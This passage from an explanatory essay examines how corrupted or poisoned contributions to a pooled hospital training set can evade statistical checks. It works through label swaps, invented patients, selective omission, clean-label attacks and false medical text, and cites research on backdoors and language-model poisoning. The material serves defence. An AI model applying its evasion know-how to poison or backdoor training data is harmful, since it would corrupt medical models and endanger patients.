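If an honest dataset and a corrupt one have the same statistics, f receives the same input and returns the same verdict for both. Even if the hospitals tightened the limits or replaced the rule with a neural network, the two datasets would still pass or fail together. The only remedy is to compute another statistic on which the two datasets differ.

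Almost all the statistics in the four checks are marginal, meaning each describes a single column. The main exceptions are rules that span columns, such as limits on BMI, and the duplicate check, which compares whole rows but only counts matches.

### A marker that no longer predicts illness

Suppose Hospital C has 10,000 patients, of whom 2,500 have a high level of the blood marker. Of these, 1,500 are ill, compared with 500 of the other 7,500. Someone then changes the label to "healthy" for 1,000 ill patients with a high level, and to "ill" for 1,000 healthy patients with a low level.

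| Group | Patients | Ill before | Ill after |
|---|---|---|---|
| High marker | 2,500 | 1,500 (60%) | 500 (20%) |
| Low marker | 7,500 | 500 (6.7%) | 1,500 (20%) |
| All | 10,000 | 2,000 (20%) | 2,000 (20%) |

Now 20 per cent of each group is ill, so the marker no longer predicts illness. The ages, weights and marker levels have not changed, and the label column still contains 2,000 ones and 8,000 zeros, so every mean and histogram matches exactly. The number of repeated rows may change a little, but the hospitals already have to tolerate some repeats.

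A model trained on this table alone would learn to ignore the marker. If three honest hospitals each add 10,000 similar patients, 50 per cent of patients with a high marker are ill in the pooled data, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. The marker still helps predict illness, but patients with a high level are now five times as likely to be ill as the rest, instead of nine times. An attacker could also relabel 1,500 ill patients as healthy and 1,500 healthy patients as ill. Then nobody with a high marker at Hospital C would be recorded as ill, and the table would suggest that a high level protects against the disease.

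Counting labels can fail to reveal poisoned data, even when an attacker adds many records with the same label. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) considers this kind of attack and finds the count uninformative, because some labels were already much more common than others in the clean data. The attacker at Hospital C is even harder to catch this way, since the counts don't change at all.

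A mistake can produce the same table. If someone sorts the label column on its own and the row order is unrelated to the marker, about 20 per cent of each group will be labelled ill.

Mistakes of this kind happen in medical research. In *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, Baggerly and Coombes (2009) re-examined several studies that used gene activity to predict which drugs would work for a cancer patient. Clinical trials were already using the predictions to choose patients' treatment. In the data behind one prediction, only 84 of the 122 test samples were distinct, and some samples were labeled sensitive to the drug in one place and resistant in another. For most of the drugs they could check, at least one source had the two labels reversed.

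They also mention an earlier dataset in which someone deleted one cell from an Excel file and moved the rest of the column up, which mixed up the descriptions of about a third of the data. In a hospital table with 5,000 rows, deleting one weight near the top in this way would give almost every patient the next patient's weight, but the mean weight would typically change by only about 3 grams. Comparing the exact number of missing weights would reveal one extra blank, but only if the hospital had counted them before the deletion.

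Simple precautions can catch some of these mistakes. Baggerly and Coombes recommend using names instead of 0 and 1 as labels, and their group now looks for code that sorts one column without the others. The duplicate check could also hash each row without its label to find copies with contradictory labels, although in a four-column table many of these would be different patients who match by chance. A hospital's database could write a short hash beside each row during the export. Sorting one column would then make most of the hashes wrong, but an attacker would recompute them.

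### Declaring how columns are related

A joint statistic describes two or more columns together. If Hospital C had declared how many patients with high markers, and how many with low markers, were ill and healthy, the check would catch the relabelling, because all four counts in the data would differ from the declared ones by 1,000. As with means, the declared counts are useful only if they were computed before the corruption.

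The program in the enclave can also compute this table for every hospital and compare the results, which requires no declaration. If 60 per cent of patients with a high marker are ill at three hospitals and 20 per cent at the fourth, somebody should ask why. The hospitals would still need a tolerance for honest differences, but they should probably make this comparison, since it takes almost no extra work and covers the relationship the model is meant to learn.

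It is harder to cover every relationship. Suppose the hospitals replace their four columns with 20 that each contain yes or no.

| Tables the hospital declares | Number of tables | Numbers in them |
|---|---|---|
| Each column alone | 20 | 40 |
| Every pair of columns | 190 | 760 |
| Every group of three | 1,140 | 9,120 |
| All 20 columns together | 1 | 1,048,576 |

The last table has 2²⁰ cells, one for every possible combination of answers. With 10,000 patients, at least 99 per cent of the cells are empty, and many of the others may contain one patient. Declaring that table would amount to publishing the patients' records, which the hospitals sealed their data to avoid.

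Declaring statistics for every pair of columns is practical, but some corruption leaves all of those statistics unchanged. Suppose an illness is more common among patients who take exactly one of two drugs, A and B.

| Drugs the patient takes | Patients | Ill before | Ill after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2,500 | 250 | 750 |
| Only A | 2,500 | 750 | 250 |
| Only B | 2,500 | 750 | 250 |
| Both | 2,500 | 250 | 750 |

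Suppose corruption changes which patients are recorded as ill, but not which drugs they take. Before and after the change, 1,000 of the 5,000 patients who take drug A are recorded as ill, and so are 1,000 of the 5,000 who don't. The counts for drug B are the same, so all three two-column tables are unchanged. But a model trained on the changed data would learn that taking exactly one drug is safer than taking both or neither. A similar pattern across four columns can leave every three-column table unchanged. Real data are rarely this symmetrical, so the example mainly proves that checking every pair of columns isn't enough.

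The hospitals' table is small enough for a rough version of the full joint table. Four bands each for age, weight and marker, and two labels, give 128 cells, or an average of about 78 patients per cell in a table of 10,000. The program could compute these counts inside the enclave without publishing them. Bands this wide can hide a trigger made of ordinary values, because the trigger may depend on only one exact weight within a band.

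*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without assumptions about how the data are distributed, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. If all of Hospital C's patients with a certain combination of age, weight and marker are healthy, they may be a genuine low-risk group or rows that an attacker planted. The joint table would be the same in both cases, so even reading all of it would not show which was true.

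A defender therefore has to assume something about the backdoor. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that it is the strongest feature in the training data and derive a detection method with proven guarantees from that assumption. The guarantees don't apply if an attacker plants a weaker feature.

### Invented patients

Hospital C's 1,800 invented patients are another case. If the hospital draws each column separately from its 3,200 real rows, every histogram stays about the same, but the invented patients show no connection between marker and label. With the proportions from the example above, the share of ill patients in the padded table falls from 60 to about 46 per cent among those with a high marker, and rises from 6.7 to about 11.5 per cent among the rest. A joint table of marker and label would reveal this if the other hospitals had one from genuine data to compare it with.

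Inventing such patients takes little skill. Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, asked GPT-4o, a now-old OpenAI model, to make up 6,166 surgical patients. They gave it only the means, standard deviations and ranges of the numeric columns and the proportions for the categorical columns in a real dataset from a hospital in Seoul. In 12 of the 13 columns, the invented data did not differ significantly from the real data. One of the 12 was just the case number, and for numeric columns the test compared only means.

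Only the BMI column differed, which GPT-4o calculated from each patient's height and weight. The mean was 23.60 in the invented data and 23.32 in the real data. GPT-4o seems not to have preserved the link between height and weight. Tall people tend to weigh more, which keeps BMI within a fairly narrow range. Drawing heights and weights separately, using the means and spreads of the invented data, gives a mean BMI of about 23.6 and a standard deviation of about 5. The published confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 5.2 for the invented patients and 3.6 for the real ones. Barr and colleagues did not test whether other relationships between columns were preserved.

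A hospital that has real patients to imitate could do better by fitting a statistical model to whole rows and drawing new patients from it, so that the joint tables match too. But the closer the invented patients are to real ones, the less they distort the trained model. The main harms are then payment for patients who don't exist and a false impression of how much evidence supports the model's predictions. Only an audit is likely to catch this kind of fabrication.

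### Patients left out

Omission is harder to notice, because every record that remains is true. Starting again from 10,000 patients, Hospital C could leave out all 500 ill patients with a low marker. That alone would lower the share of ill patients from 20 to about 16 per cent, so the hospital would also leave out 2,000 healthy patients to bring it back to 20.

| | In the hospital's files | In its contribution |
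|---|---|---|
| High marker, ill | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| High marker, healthy | 1,000 | 375 |
| Low marker, ill | 500 | 0 |
| Low marker, healthy | 7,000 | 5,625 |
| Total | 10,000 | 7,500 |
| Share with a high marker | 25% | 25% |
| Share ill | 20% | 20% |

In this table, nobody with a low marker becomes ill. A model trained on it alone would learn to predict that patients with a low marker will stay healthy, even though they make up a quarter of the hospital's ill patients. If the hospital chooses carefully among the healthy patients, the ages and weights hardly need to change. Someone could then detect the omission only from the total, and only if they knew it should be 10,000.

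Pooling the data with that of three honest hospitals of the same size limits the harm, because 5.3 per cent of patients with a low marker in the pooled data are ill, instead of 6.7 per cent. An omission does more harm if the hospital is the only one that treats a particular group, such as children, because the other hospitals' data can't fill the gap.

To find omitted patients, an auditor has to start with a sample of patient files, say 200, and look for each patient in the table. Checking 200 rows of the table against the files only confirms that those patients exist, so it can't reveal who is missing. Some patients will be absent for good reasons, such as withdrawn consent, so the hospital should list its exclusion rules in the manifest.

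Researchers know little about how well deletion attacks work. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that almost all the literature concerns attackers who insert or replace data. They recommend more research on attacks that delete whole records or passages within them.

### Correctly labelled records that mislead

An attacker can also leave the labels unchanged and slightly alter the other values. Fendley and colleagues define a clean-label attack as one in which a human would judge the label of every altered record correct. With photographs, the attacker typically changes the pixels too little for a person to notice, but enough to alter what the model learns. One aim is to make the trained model misclassify a single chosen image while performing normally on everything else.

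Even opening the file might not expose poisoned images that have correct labels. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected data from 16 attacks and missed over 86 per cent of such images. So the secrecy of the enclave isn't the main obstacle to detecting them.

SAGE, Han and colleagues' own method, starts from a small number of images that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. It then removes training images that resemble the poisoned ones more than the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of attacks without a trigger and discarded less than 2 per cent of the training data.

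The method's main requirement is a few records that the hospitals know to be poisoned, and they would struggle to provide these. Earlier methods need only clean examples, but Han and colleagues report that the performance of five such methods collapsed when less than 1 per cent of the reference data was poisoned. A single poisoned image made one of them, which uses 100 reference images, perform worse than guessing.

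These results may not apply to the hospitals' table, because an attacker can adjust thousands of numbers in an image but only three in a patient's row. Small changes to three numbers probably have less effect, although nobody seems to have tested this on sealed medical tables. If an attacker did raise some patients' weights by half a kilogram and lower others' by the same amount, none of the four checks would detect it.

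### Well-formed letters with false content

Text gives an attacker more ways to evade these checks. A discharge letter can recommend a dangerous dose and still have the right length, the right language code and a unique identifier. It passes a schema check because its form is correct, and a duplicate check if its wording is new. The number of letters also matches the declared count.

A very small amount of false text may affect a language model. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into 0.001 per cent of a training dataset. The model gave 4.8 per cent more harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them, but its scores on standard language tests did not change. Hospitals that evaluate their finished model with such tests might miss the corruption too.

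Alber and colleagues compared the model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. This caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful answers, and 81.3 per cent of the answers it flagged were harmful. The hospitals could try the same comparison on their letters before training. It would help catch errors in general claims, such as a wrong dose, but a database of medical facts cannot confirm that a particular patient had a stroke in March.

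### Filters that read the text itself

Corruption that gets past the four checks may still be easy for another program to find. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to let the owner of a text collection prove that someone trained a model on it. Documents added to the collection taught a language model a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. These documents made up less than 0.005 per cent of the training tokens, and the models' benchmark scores did not differ significantly from those of clean models.

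So small a share would hardly move any summary statistic, according to the earlier arithmetic on tolerances. Yet when the researchers ran an off-the-shelf program that rates text quality, it classified every added document as low quality. The documents were mostly strings of unrelated words, which would have made any reader suspicious. The program caught them because it assesses the words of each document together, which a histogram of document lengths does not do.

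Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to disguise the documents, and they expect that later versions could be stealthier. They also don't report how much ordinary text the program rates as low quality. This matters to the hospitals because doctors' hurried notes, full of abbreviations, might get a low rating too.

Other filters look for relationships across a whole collection. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that poisoned records must push the model in the same direction to have any effect, so they should have something in common even if each looks normal. Its filter for captioned images looks for patterns such as very different images that share a phrase, or similar images with unrelated captions. These are joint statistics of a kind, and the filter can compute them before training by using existing models to compare images and texts.

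In tests against 19 attack variants, the filter removed on average 98.4 per cent of the poisoned examples and 5.4 per cent of the clean ones. After models were trained on the remaining data, 13 of the 19 variants succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time. But some attackers who knew how the filter worked got past it, and it also removed data from collections with no poison. If a similar filter removed 5.4 per cent of 20,000 genuine patient records, the hospitals would lose 1,080 of them. Many would probably belong to patients with rare conditions, since unusual but harmless examples can also get extreme scores, as Li and colleagues note.

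By contrast, the attack in *Phantom Transfer*, which depends on the share of bad data, survived all 11 data-level defences that the researchers tested.

A filter that reads text is worth adding if the hospitals contribute letters, because it can stop undisguised attacks. It needs far more computing power than the four checks but much less than training a large model.

### Corruption types and the four checks

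The table below covers the main examples so far. "Above a certain size" means a check catches the corruption only if the values are far enough off or enough records are affected. A dash means the check doesn't run because the data table has already failed.

The last column compares single-column statistics, assuming that the hospital computed them before any mistake happened but after any deliberate corruption, as a careful attacker would. Outside figures, such as a registry's count of cases, could catch some deliberate corruption above a certain size.

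| Corruption | Format and schema | Value range | Duplicates | Declared statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake: a column is absent or has the wrong name | Caught | – | – | – |
| Mistake: too many weights are missing | Above a certain size | Not seen | Not seen | Caught |
| Mistake: an age of 43 becomes 430 | Not seen | Caught | Not seen | Above a certain size |
| Mistake: weights are in pounds | Not seen | Above a certain size | Not seen | Caught |
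| Mistake: the export stops halfway | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen | Caught |
| Mistake: someone sorts the labels separately | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen |
| Deliberate: copied rows with new patient codes | Not seen | Not seen | Above a certain size | Not seen |
| Deliberate: invented patients with ordinary values | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen |
| Deliberate: selective omission of patients | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen |
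| Deliberate: labels exchanged between patients with high and low markers | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen |
| Deliberate: slightly altered records with correct labels | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen |
| Deliberate: well-formed letters with false content | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen |
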